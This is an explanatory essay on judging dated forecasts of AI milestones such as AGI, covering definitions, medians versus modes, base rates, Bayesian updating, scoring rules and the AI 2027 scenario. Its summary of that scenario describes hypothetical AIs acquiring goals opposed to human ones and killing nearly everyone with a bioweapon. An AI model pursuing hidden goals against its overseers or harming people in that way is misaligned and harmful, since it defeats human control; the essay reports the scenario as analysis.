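# How much to believe precise forecasts of AI milestones: base rates, evidence and calibration

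## What a dated forecast of AI says

A dated forecast of AI gives a year, or a probability and a year, for an AI milestone. A common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do, though people define it differently. Researchers, heads of companies, investors and professional forecasters publish such forecasts, and other people plan around them when they invest, write rules or choose a career. How much to believe a forecast depends on the evidence behind it and on how similar earlier forecasts turned out. But readers first need to know what the forecaster meant, and two forecasts from 2026 show how much that can vary.

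Nathan Benaich, who invests in AI companies, publishes the State of AI Report every fall. He launched the ninth edition on October 8 in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), which describes the practice of making predictions each year and grading them later. The nine new predictions appear in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). Eight of them describe an event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a dispute rule that settles who is liable when an AI agent buys something. The last is only the words "AGI 2027".

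The other forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute keeps a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at forecasting). In April and May 2026, it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor. The experts' median forecast was 2050.

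The two forecasts are 23 years apart, but nobody can tell whether they are about the same event, because only the institute said what it was forecasting. Lee (2026) makes this point in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to grade "AGI 2027", and adds that the accompanying explanation offers no reason beyond the speed of AI progress. At the end of 2027, readers will be able to say either that AGI has obviously arrived or that it is years away, and no observation will prove them wrong.

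"AGI 2027" lacks resolution criteria, the rules fixed in advance that decide whether a forecast came true. Benaich's team normally supplies them, and the published grading rules of the State of AI Report (2026) call for a named event, a threshold and a deadline. In 2025, the team predicted that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from checkout by AI agents, and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion. Agents did start buying things, and the founder of one company reported roughly $1 billion a year in transactions, but on the available evidence neither threshold was met and the team recorded a miss. Lee thinks this was the most useful prediction of its year because checking it against a threshold showed that shopping by agents is happening but still small. "AGI 2027" has at most a loose deadline. The predictions cover the twelve months from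 October 2026, so "2027" could mean by the next edition or by December 31.

Lee also defends the line as possibly a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary, never meant as a measurement, which is plausible. Lee's other defense is that leaving AGI undefined might be the honest choice, since a strict definition pushes the date back and a loose one means AGI has already arrived. But if the date depends that much on the definition, that seems to be a reason to include one, because readers learn very little from a date without it.

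### What the panel's 2050 means

The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the panel gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If one person had given all these median answers, their unconditional chances would be 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance would reach 50% somewhere in the later 2050s.

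The panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which is a little different from forecasting AGI. In *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, the blogger titotal calculated how much this can matter, using a 2025 question from the same panel about whether AI progress would be "rapid". Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, expects the panel to recognize it 90% of the time if it happens, and expects the panel to declare it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance that the panel declares rapid progress is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the panelist's own 23%. The institute's staff replied, reasonably, that they can score a panel's vote later, whereas people may never agree on whether progress "really" was rapid. The 2026 definition of AGI is also much tighter than "rapid progress",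 which probably leaves less room for the panel's vote to differ from the truth.

Definitions don't account for all the disagreement over dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also chose 2027, but they specified the milestone. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" that year, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That requires more ability than the panel's 90th percentile, yet even the low end of their range exceeds the 20% chance that the panel's figures imply for 2039. Some of the gap may come from the panel's extra conditions on price and commercial availability, and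 some from timing, because Lifland and colleagues wrote in November, after new estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. But a real difference of opinion surely remains. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, found such differences in the field generally, with people who have similar training, work in the same organization and see the same data often coming to very different conclusions.

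### Median, mode, target and story

Suppose the milestone has a proper definition. The year can still stand for several things, and the easiest way to see this is to write out what a forecaster might believe. A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, stated as a probability from 0 to 1 (someone who would think it fair to bet at even odds on rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.5 in rain). A forecaster who is unsure when a milestone will arrive has a credence for each year. Here is an invented set:

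| Year | Chance that the milestone arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 14% | 22% |
| 2029 | 11% | 33% |
| 2030 | 8% | 41% |
| 2031 | 6% | 47% |
| 2032 | 5% | 52% |
| 2033 or later, or never | 48% | |

The modal date, meaning the single most likely year, is 2028. The median date, by which the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, is 2032. They come apart because the distribution is skewed. Arrival can't come earlier than now, so the early chances bunch up in a few years, while the late ones spread thinly over decades. This forecaster can truthfully say "2028 is my most likely year" and also believe there is a 78% chance that 2028 will end without the milestone. (An average date would be no help here, since part of the last row is "never", and there is no way to average that in.)

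A forecaster who publishes only "2028" or only "2032" is giving a point forecast, which is one date with no spread around it. The reader can't recover the table from that date, or even tell which column it came from.

Other years are targets or story dates rather than estimates. A company's target is the date by which it is trying to do something. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that the company is setting its sights on superintelligence, and if he attached a year to that, the year would describe an intention. Managers often set deadlines they expect to miss, because a tight deadline gets people moving, so a target is compatible with almost any credence that it will be met. A story date is the year in which an author sets a scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* months after publication to clarify that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians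 were somewhat later. The lead author's median had already moved to 2028 before the scenario came out, as a co-author explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and the story kept its original date partly because changing it would have been annoying.

You can usually tell what a forecast date means by asking how likely the forecaster thinks it is that the date will pass before the milestone is reached. The answer is 50% for a median date and 78% for the modal date in the table. A forecaster who has only a target or a story may not have an answer.

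### How evidence changes a credence

The usual starting point for judging a forecast is a base rate, which is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases. If 12 of a city's last 40 construction projects finished on schedule, the base rate is 30%. The set of cases is called the reference class, and choosing a different one can change the base rate a lot. If the forecast is about a tunnel, and all four tunnels among those 40 projects ran late, the reference class "tunnels" gives a base rate of zero. Neither class is clearly right, because the 40 mixed projects are only loosely comparable and four tunnels are very few. The forecasting guide on the discussion site LessWrong calls this the reference class problem, and recommends using a base rate as a first estimate and then adjusting it for the particulars of the case.

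Bayes' rule governs the adjustment. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so that a probability of 25% becomes odds of 1 to 3. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true as it is if the claim is false.

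Someone waiting for a parcel thinks there is a 25% chance it will come today, which is odds of 1 to 3. Then a delivery van stops in the street. A van stops there on 90% of the days when this person has a parcel coming, and on 30% of other days to deliver to the neighbors, so the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 3, or a 50% chance. If the initial chance had been 1%, the same van would have raised it only to about 3%. If vans stopped in that street every day, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and seeing one would not change the chance.

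A published forecast is evidence in the same sense as the van. Its strength depends on how much more likely the forecaster would be to announce "2027" if the milestone were coming in 2027 than if it weren't.

### The milestone, the forecaster and the track record

People who argue about a date like 2027 tend to confuse three questions: how probable the milestone is by that date, how reliable the forecaster is, and how often forecasts of this kind come true. Benaich's team has kept a record that makes these questions easy to separate.

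By its own grading, the State of AI Report team has had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses in 69 predictions since 2018, a strict hit rate of 48%. The rate depends on which predictions are counted: only two of the ten from 2025 were hits, compared with nine of the 16 research predictions from 2018 to 2024. Most of the 69 predictions concerned a single company, law or research result, which makes them poor comparisons for AGI under anything like the panel's definition, so 48% is not the probability of "AGI 2027".

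Many of the team's predictions were for unusual events, and getting half of those right within a year is a good result, so a score of 48% doesn't mean the team is unreliable either. Anyone can score better by predicting that nothing much will happen. Reliability also varies by subject. In the predictions made up to 2024, with half credit for partial hits, the team scored 75% on what the industry would do and 38% on geopolitics.

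This record can't test calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Benaich's team states no probabilities to check. The institute's panelists do, but their AGI forecasts may take decades to resolve, and Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

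In 2023 Benaich's team predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. The team recorded a miss in 2024, but the milestone was reached later. It says most of its misses were wrong more about timing than about direction. So a poor success rate for forecasts that name a single year is a reason to doubt the year, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the milestone will come a few years later. Someone could respect Benaich's record and believe that one-year predictions of AGI nearly always fail, yet still think AGI is more likely than not by the end of 2030 because of evidence about AI systems themselves.

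## Why an exact forecast starts with a low probability

Someone who names a year for an AI milestone will probably be wrong, even with an excellent understanding of the field, because one year is a small target. The chance of being right can be calculated from a hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a milestone has a hazard rate of 8% a year from the start of 2027 (an invented figure). The chance that four years pass without it is 0.92⁴, or about 72%, which leaves a 28% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030. The chance that three years pass without it and it then arrives *in* 2030 is 0.92³ × 0.08, or about 6%. A named month of 2030 has about a twelfth of that chance, or 0.5%.

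All three numbers come from the same belief about AI, but the claims need very different amounts of evidence. By Bayes' rule, bringing "by the end of 2030" up to even odds takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while "in 2030" takes a ratio of about 15 and "in June 2030" about 190. Hardly anyone has evidence about AI that could distinguish June 2030 from May or July.

In this example, the most likely year for the milestone is 2027, even though the median date is in 2035. The chance is 8.0% for 2027, 7.4% for 2028 and 6.8% for 2029, and it keeps falling because the milestone can arrive in a later year only if it didn't arrive earlier. If 2027 passes without the milestone and the hazard rate stays the same, 2028 becomes the most likely year, and then 2029. A forecaster could correctly name the current year as the most likely one every January, even though each of those years has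 a 92% chance of ending without the milestone.

### Why people give narrow answers anyway

A forecaster who predicted a milestone "between 2027 and 2200" would almost never be wrong, but nobody would find the forecast useful. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) describes this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) recounts one of their studies, in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300. The participants knew that the right answer was 159, yet 90% of them preferred 140–150, which excludes it. That seems reasonable, since the narrow range is off by only nine and the wide one is nearly worthless. In an everyday example from Mandelkern and a co-author, someone asked who will win the Republican nomination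 can say "Trump", which is more informative, or "Trump or DeSantis", which is more likely to be right.

This is why "it missed the exact date" is a poor test of a forecast. By that test 50–300 is the better answer about the United Nations, and someone who knows the 8% hazard rate perfectly fails nearly every time. The test also counts a miss by two months the same as a miss by twenty years. (It is a fair test of someone who claimed to be 95% sure of the date.)

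Yaniv and Foster prefer to divide the error by the precision that the forecaster claimed:

normalized error = (true value − midpoint of the range) / width of the range

For the United Nations question, the range 120–140 has a normalized error of about 1.5 and the range 130–132 has one of 14, although their midpoints are almost equally far from the correct answer. The same applies to dates. If a milestone arrives at the start of 2033, a four-year range centered on the start of 2029 has a normalized error of 1, while a forecast of "the first quarter of 2029" has an error of about 16.

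People tend to give ranges that are too narrow, even when asked for ones they are almost sure of. Yaniv and Foster had 43 people answer 42 general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 95% sure of, and the ranges contained the truth 43% of the time. To reach 95%, the median participant would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide. Yaniv and Foster argue that people use a range to show the rough size of their likely error, not to set a near-certain boundary. When another group could choose how coarse an answer to give, their errors were more than ten times the width of the range in only 1.8% of cases. So a listener who takes "around 2030" to mean "within some years of 2030" probably understands it as the speaker intended. But these questions had known answers, like the height of Mount Everest, and errors could easily be larger relative to the stated precision for a technology that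 doesn't exist yet.

Yaniv and Foster also point out that listeners immediately reward a forecaster for being informative, but can reward accuracy only once the answer is known. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise their answers would be, and found that they often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, particularly when they knew little. When the experimenters allowed "don't know" as an answer, people used it to avoid the conflict between being informative and being accurate. So an exact date is weak evidence that the forecaster knows a lot.

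### Marking a whole distribution

A better way to test a forecaster is to ask for a probability for every year and then apply a proper scoring rule, which is a way of marking forecasts under which stating one's real credence gives the best expected score. A common one is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Here are two invented forecasters:

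| When the milestone arrives | Narrow forecast | Log score | Wide forecast | Log score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | −2.30 | 10% | −2.30 |
| 2028 | 70% | −0.36 | 20% | −1.61 |
| 2029 | 10% | −2.30 | 15% | −1.90 |
| 2030 | 5% | −3.00 | 10% | −2.30 |
| 2031 or later, or never | 5% | −3.00 | 45% | −0.80 |

Both forecasters consider 2028 the most likely year, so they would have looked identical if each had published only that date. Their full distributions distinguish them. The narrow forecaster does much better if the milestone arrives in 2028 and much worse if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030. These differences correspond to likelihood ratios. Arrival in 2028 is 3.5 times as probable on the narrow forecast as on the wide one (70/20), and no arrival by the end of 2030 is nine times as probable on the wide forecast as on the narrow one (45/5).

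Forecasters expect the best log score from publishing the credences they actually hold, whether wide or narrow. Someone who holds the wide credences expects −1.43 from publishing them and −2.29 from publishing the narrow ones, while someone who holds the narrow credences expects −1.01 from publishing them and −1.70 from publishing the wide ones. A forecast that puts 100% on one year scores minus infinity if that year is wrong.

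The log score gives no credit for a near miss. In this table, the narrow forecaster gets −3.00 whether the milestone arrives in 2030 or 2060. The continuous ranked probability score gives credit for near misses by comparing the forecast chance that the milestone arrives by the end of each year with whether it had arrived by then. Ranges are harder to score. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* explains in its discussion that people who are rewarded for including the truth will just widen their ranges, and that if narrowness is rewarded too, somebody has to decide how large that reward should be.

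Some AI forecasters publish distributions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's distribution for the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. All three assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland gave the same chances for June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. If the automated coder arrives in 2035, both medians will have been too early, but only Kokotajlo will have put the chance of an arrival that late below 10%.

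### Claims made of many details

Describing how a milestone comes about makes a forecast more exact, as naming a month does, and each added detail likewise lowers the probability. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Most people would call each step probable, so they can easily assume the whole story is probable too.

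Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) showed how strong this tendency is in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

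The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who *isn't* a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem because nobody saw both options. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts at a forecasting conference for the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations that year. The first group's estimates averaged 0.14%, and the second group's averaged 0.47%. Presumably the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

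In *Burdensome Details*, an essay on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) advises readers to ask how the author knows each detail of a story. One of his examples is a futurist who describes a nanotechnology arms race that begins when China rejects a treaty. Even a reader who finds the arms race plausible should ask how the futurist knows that it will be China. If the futurist has no answer, the detail makes the story more vivid but less likely.

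But multiplying can also produce a probability that is too low. In *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (August 2015), Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A single case can't show that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The method is flawed, though, because a candidate who clears the first hurdles has shown unexpected strength, so the chance at the later ones should go up. With 50% at the first hurdle and 80% at each of the other five, the overall chance is 16%.

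Multiplying can also mislead because many outcomes can come about in more than one way. If the ten-step story ends with AGI, its 11% is only the chance of reaching AGI by those ten steps. With five independent routes like it, the chance that at least one works would be over 40%. A skeptic can make nearly anything look impossible by inventing enough steps, estimating each a little low, and ignoring the possibility that some are unnecessary. Forecasters who multiply should therefore say whether the product is the probability of one particular route or of reaching the outcome by any route.

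### AI 2027 as a test case

Kokotajlo and colleagues filled their 2025 scenario with details because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". Lifland, a co-author, summarized the plot in episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. Through 2026, the AIs of a fictional company, OpenBrain, get better at coding and speed up AI research. In early 2027, when they have nearly automated coding, China steals the leading model. During 2027, the AIs build better versions of themselves until they are far beyond the best humans at every cognitive task, and they develop goals that conflict with human ones. A committee of officials and people from the company then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, robots build an industrial economy, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everybody with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months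 and switches to a safer design.

*AI 2027* tells one exact story, which its authors never thought was likely. Lifland told AXRP that they forced themselves to pick one specific set of goals for the AIs, and recalled giving that set perhaps 10% or 20%. *Comments on AI 2027* called the title odd because the forecasters' medians for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033, and argued that events would discredit the warning just before people needed it. Lifland replied that the forecasters with the 2028 and 2033 medians hadn't written the scenario. Those who wrote it had a modal date of about 2027 and all gave at least about a 20% chance by then, with Kokotajlo giving nearly 50%. Astral Codex Ten similarly advised reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a 20% chance that things move at least that quickly.

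Lifland's defense is sound but incomplete, because readers did misunderstand the title. In early 2026, the Guardian and other newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the authors' own organization, the AI Futures Project, explains that the articles had compared the old modal date with newer figures of a different kind, such as medians. When medians are compared with medians, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Those are real delays, but nobody had been confident of 2027. Lifland conceded in the exchange with the critic that the authors should plausibly have given the story a later date, and told AXRP that the title had drawn more attention to 2027 than they had expected.

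The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, attacked the scenario's details, calling it "a house of improbable longshots". Marcus supposed that it needs eight things to happen, gave each a 5% chance, treated them as independent for simplicity, and multiplied them to get about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus meant this as an illustration, but such a product is unreliable when its inputs are guesses. If each step were instead 80% likely given the earlier ones, the joint chance would be 17%, about four billion times higher. The steps also clearly aren't independent. If AI automates coding in early 2027, governments are far more likely to get involved and rivals are far more likely to try to steal the AI.

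The darker ending closes with AI replacing humanity with domesticated human-like creatures. Marcus also concluded that the chance of this happening within a decade is indistinguishable from zero. He may be right, but that doesn't make superhuman AI equally unlikely, and he didn't rule out AGI within ten years.

Marcus's argument about delay is much stronger. The steps come in sequence, so a delay in one delays everything after it. An author who always writes the most likely next event will tend to finish too early. Suppose a story has three steps, and each takes one year with a 60% chance and three years with a 40% chance. One year is the most likely duration for every step, so the author writes a three-year story. But the chance that all three steps are quick is only 22%. The most likely total is five years, which has a 43% chance.

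Lifland described a related problem on AXRP. If something wild has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any one month leaves it out. But the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 52%, so a story that combines the most likely version of each month is too tame. Lifland thinks the authors probably should have included more wild events, though critics would then have had more to mock.

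Lifland's general answer to such criticism is that adding detail makes a claim less likely to be true but is still worthwhile, because it gives people specific hypotheses to dispute. The authors also learned from trying for some time to write an ending in which the slowdown lasts long enough to make the AIs reliably safe, because they couldn't find political assumptions that made it believable. Lifland was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios other people wrote, given how much attention the original received. The details still seem worth having for readers who want to find out which assumptions matter, but they are much less useful for estimating the probability of AGI in 2027, which also depends on all the other possible scenarios.

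### Grading the pace

The details also let people check the scenario before 2027 is over. In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantitative prediction, it estimated a pace, where 1 means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. Averaging within categories first gave an overall estimate of about 65% of the scenario's pace. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because it is more uncertain about what AI will be able to do with computing power than about how much there will be.

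The individual results varied a lot. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The scenario had a company worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that valuation in October. It also put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors judged the real lead to be two months at most.

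A count of hits and misses would correctly record the valuation as a miss, but it would not show that the valuation reached $500 billion four months late rather than never. The pace of progress shows that difference and can also be used to estimate a new date. The scenario starts in April 2025 and has AI automating coding around the beginning of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of that speed, it would take 1.75 / 0.75, or about 2.3 years, and coding automation would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

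In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90%, depending on the choice of metrics and how to average them, and used 75% to calculate the mid-2027 date for coding automation. Part of the rise came from a change in what the AI Futures Project counted. It dropped older predictions, including those for the mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress had been surprisingly slow. The biggest error in the August grading was about public awareness of AI, which a survey showed hadn't risen as predicted. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author accepted that they perhaps should have left this prediction out, since public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster. Some predictions have no pace to measure, such as the scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects in mid-2026. As far as Lifland and colleagues could tell in August, that hadn't happened.

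A steady pace is also an assumption. In a February calculation, a steady pace of 65% meant that the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. That delay is about as long as the delay to automated coding from lowering the pace from 90% to 60%.

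More importantly, the grading covers the part of the story in which progress is fairly ordinary. The boldest claim in *AI 2027* is that AI will then speed up its own development so much that it goes from automated coding to superintelligence within about a year. A company's revenue in 2025 is poor evidence for or against that. The most relevant metric is how much AI already speeds up the software side of AI research, which is also among the hardest to grade. One author explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, and that the metric scored only 17% mainly because they had revised their estimate of what the speed-up was in April 2025. They later estimated that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was roughly what they had originally thought it was at the start of the year. The AI Futures Project thinks this arguably makes the grade too harsh, and says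 it is very uncertain about the true level.

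## What a number given without reasons adds

If a milestone has a hazard rate of 8% a year, its chance of arriving in 2030 is 6.2%. Suppose someone predicts 2030 without giving reasons. There is no argument to check, but the prediction is still evidence. Its weight is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the person would be to say "2030" if the milestone were going to arrive that year as if it weren't.

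A hypothetical forecaster says "2030" 30% of the time when 2030 is right and 10% of the time when it's wrong. The ratio of these rates is 3, so hearing "2030" turns odds of 0.066 to 1 into 0.2 to 1 and raises the probability from 6.2% to about 17%. If the forecaster instead said "2030" 30% of the time whatever the truth, perhaps because it is a round number, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 6.2%.

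A rise to 17% may look small. But when a good forecaster misses, the miss is usually a near one, so "2030" is also evidence for 2029 and 2031. Here is the 30% forecaster in more detail:

| When the milestone arrives | Chance before the forecast | How often this forecaster says "2030" in such cases | Chance after the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 or 2028 | 15% | 9% | 12% |
| 2029 to 2031 | 19% | 30% | 50% |
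| 2032 to 2036 | 22% | 9% | 18% |
| 2037 or later, or never | 43% | 5% | 19% |

The forecast raises the chance that the milestone arrives within a year of 2030 from 19% to 50%, though the chance that it arrives in 2030 itself is still only 17%. So a date given without reasons by a decent forecaster can be good evidence about roughly when something will happen, even if it is unlikely to happen in that exact year.

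### When several people name the same year

If a second, independent forecaster of the same quality also says "2030", the reader multiplies the odds by 3 again and reaches about 37%. Independent here means that, for any given true date, knowing one forecast doesn't help to predict the other. The two forecasters may agree because both are good at finding the truth, but not because one listened to the other.

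If the newcomer just repeats the date, the probability stays at 17%, because a copier would have said "2030" whether it was right or wrong. If the newcomer copies half the time and otherwise thinks independently, the probability rises only to 19%. The chance of hearing "2030" again is then 65% if 2030 is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) and 55% if it's wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), a ratio of about 1.2, compared with 3 for a fully independent newcomer.

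Most people who forecast AI read the same papers and look at the same charts, so their errors are partly correlated. If n forecasters make equally large errors, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, then their average is as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above two.

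### Why people rightly believe a lottery result

One shortcut is to disbelieve every exact forecast, because the claim is very improbable and people are often wrong. David Hume gave a famous version of this argument in "Of Miracles", where he wrote that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

Richard Price, who had published Thomas Bayes's work on probability, replied to Hume in a 1767 book. *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) calls the reply a direct probabilistic challenge and says its basic point was that Hume underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses. Price also observed that any particular lottery result is extremely unlikely beforehand, yet an ordinary person's report is enough to convince us of it.

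The arithmetic supports Price. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets, and a newspaper that prints the wrong number 1% of the time reports that ticket 482,113 won. If that ticket won, the chance of this report is 99%. If another ticket won, the newspaper must make a mistake and happen to pick 482,113 from the 999,999 wrong numbers, and the chance of that is about 1 in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 99 million, which turns prior odds of one in a million into 99 to 1. The shortcut fails because a false report of that exact number is even less probable than that number winning.

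This argument doesn't apply to a futurist's forecast. Someone at the newspaper, or a source it relied on, saw the draw. A mistaken report could give any of a million numbers, with none favored, and the real winner would complain about the mistake. Nobody has seen 2030, and mistaken forecasts cluster on a few popular years. If one in ten mistaken forecasters says "2030", the likelihood ratio for a forecaster about whom the reader knows nothing else can't exceed 10, even if everyone would have said "2030" had it been right.

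The shortcut can also lead to too much trust. In *Hume, Miracles, and Probabilities*, Peter Millican imagines "Psychic Sam", who advertises predictions for local lotteries in many newspapers, hoping that one success will make him famous and people will overlook the failures. You buy ticket 3247, the last one sold from a supply of 9,999, and Sam has predicted that it will win. On one reading of Hume's rule, a prediction is credible if the event is more probable than a false report of it. Sam's prediction meets this test, because your chance of winning is 1 in 3,247 and the chance that he would name your ticket is about 1 in 9,999. But the advertisement is worthless as evidence, since Sam was just as likely to name your ticket if it was going to lose.

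Sam's advertisement does put 3247 in your mind, which can mislead you. Yudkowsky calls this "privileging the hypothesis" in a LessWrong essay. In one of his examples, a detective in a city of a million people has no evidence about a murder but proposes considering whether Mortimer Snodgrass did it. Most of the work of solving the case is getting from a million suspects to a handful, and the detective has skipped it. In the same way, people who spend an afternoon debating whether AGI will come in 2030 because a stranger named that year would have debated 2034 if the stranger had named it instead.

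### Experts as instruments

Peter Morris set out the general method in *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974). The reader starts with their own credences, estimates how likely the expert would be to make the statement if each possible answer were true, and updates. How much the statement changes their credences depends on their model of the expert, so two readers can hear the same number, apply the method correctly, and still disagree.

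The statistician Dennis Lindley worked out versions of this for experts who give an estimate and a margin of error. The reader treats the expert like a thermometer that may read too low and be erratic. Suppose a reader expects a milestone in 2040, give or take ten years, and an expert says 2030. If this expert's dates have tended to be three years too early, with errors of about ten years around that, the reader corrects 2030 to 2033. Both estimates are now equally uncertain, so the reader settles halfway between them, in the middle of 2036. This assumes that errors are symmetrical, which is a rough approximation for dates. A forecaster who tends to be early can therefore still be useful, as long as readers know by how much.

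An expert may also state a probability, such as a 70% chance by the end of 2030. Adopting the 70% is correct if the expert is well calibrated and already knows everything relevant that the reader knows. Otherwise the number is evidence to combine with the reader's own. Suppose this expert says "70%" about 28% of the claims that turn out true and 12% of those that turn out false. Hearing "70%" then multiplies the reader's odds by 28/12, or about 2.3, which raises an initial probability of 28% to 48%.

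### Guessing the ratio

Readers have to estimate a forecaster's likelihood ratio. Past accuracy on similar questions helps, but hardly anyone has a track record of forecasting AGI dates.

Readers can check whether a forecaster's dates respond to evidence. Someone who has called AGI "two years away" every year for a decade would presumably have said so whether or not AGI was near, so the forecast has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Lifland and colleagues publish regular updates with the reasons for each change. In August 2026 they reported that their dates had become only slightly earlier, and in November they moved them a lot. This pattern fits a forecaster who responds to evidence, although one who overreacts to every new model would look similar for a while.

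Incentives mostly affect the bottom of the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that someone would make the forecast if it were false. If a company can raise more money by predicting powerful AI soon, it is more likely to make that prediction when it isn't true, so the prediction is weaker evidence. For the same reason, a forecast is stronger evidence when making it hurts the forecaster's interests.

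Private information moves the ratio the other way. AI companies use their best models before the public can, so their employees may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that people with inside information had long been "shouting from the rooftops" that progress was fast, and that outsiders should have listened. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) This argument is good to the extent that insiders would have said something else if they had seen slow progress. If they would have been equally enthusiastic either way, listeners can't learn from that enthusiasm what the insiders saw.

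### What an exact number signals

People also take a more precise estimate as a sign that the person giving it is more confident, as Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) found in *Show Me the Numbers*. This inference is reasonable if speakers match their precision to what they know, but Ackerman and Goldsmith found that they often don't. Suppose well-informed forecasters give exact percentages 60% of the time and badly informed ones 40%. Then hearing an exact percentage multiplies the odds that the forecaster is well informed by only 1.5.

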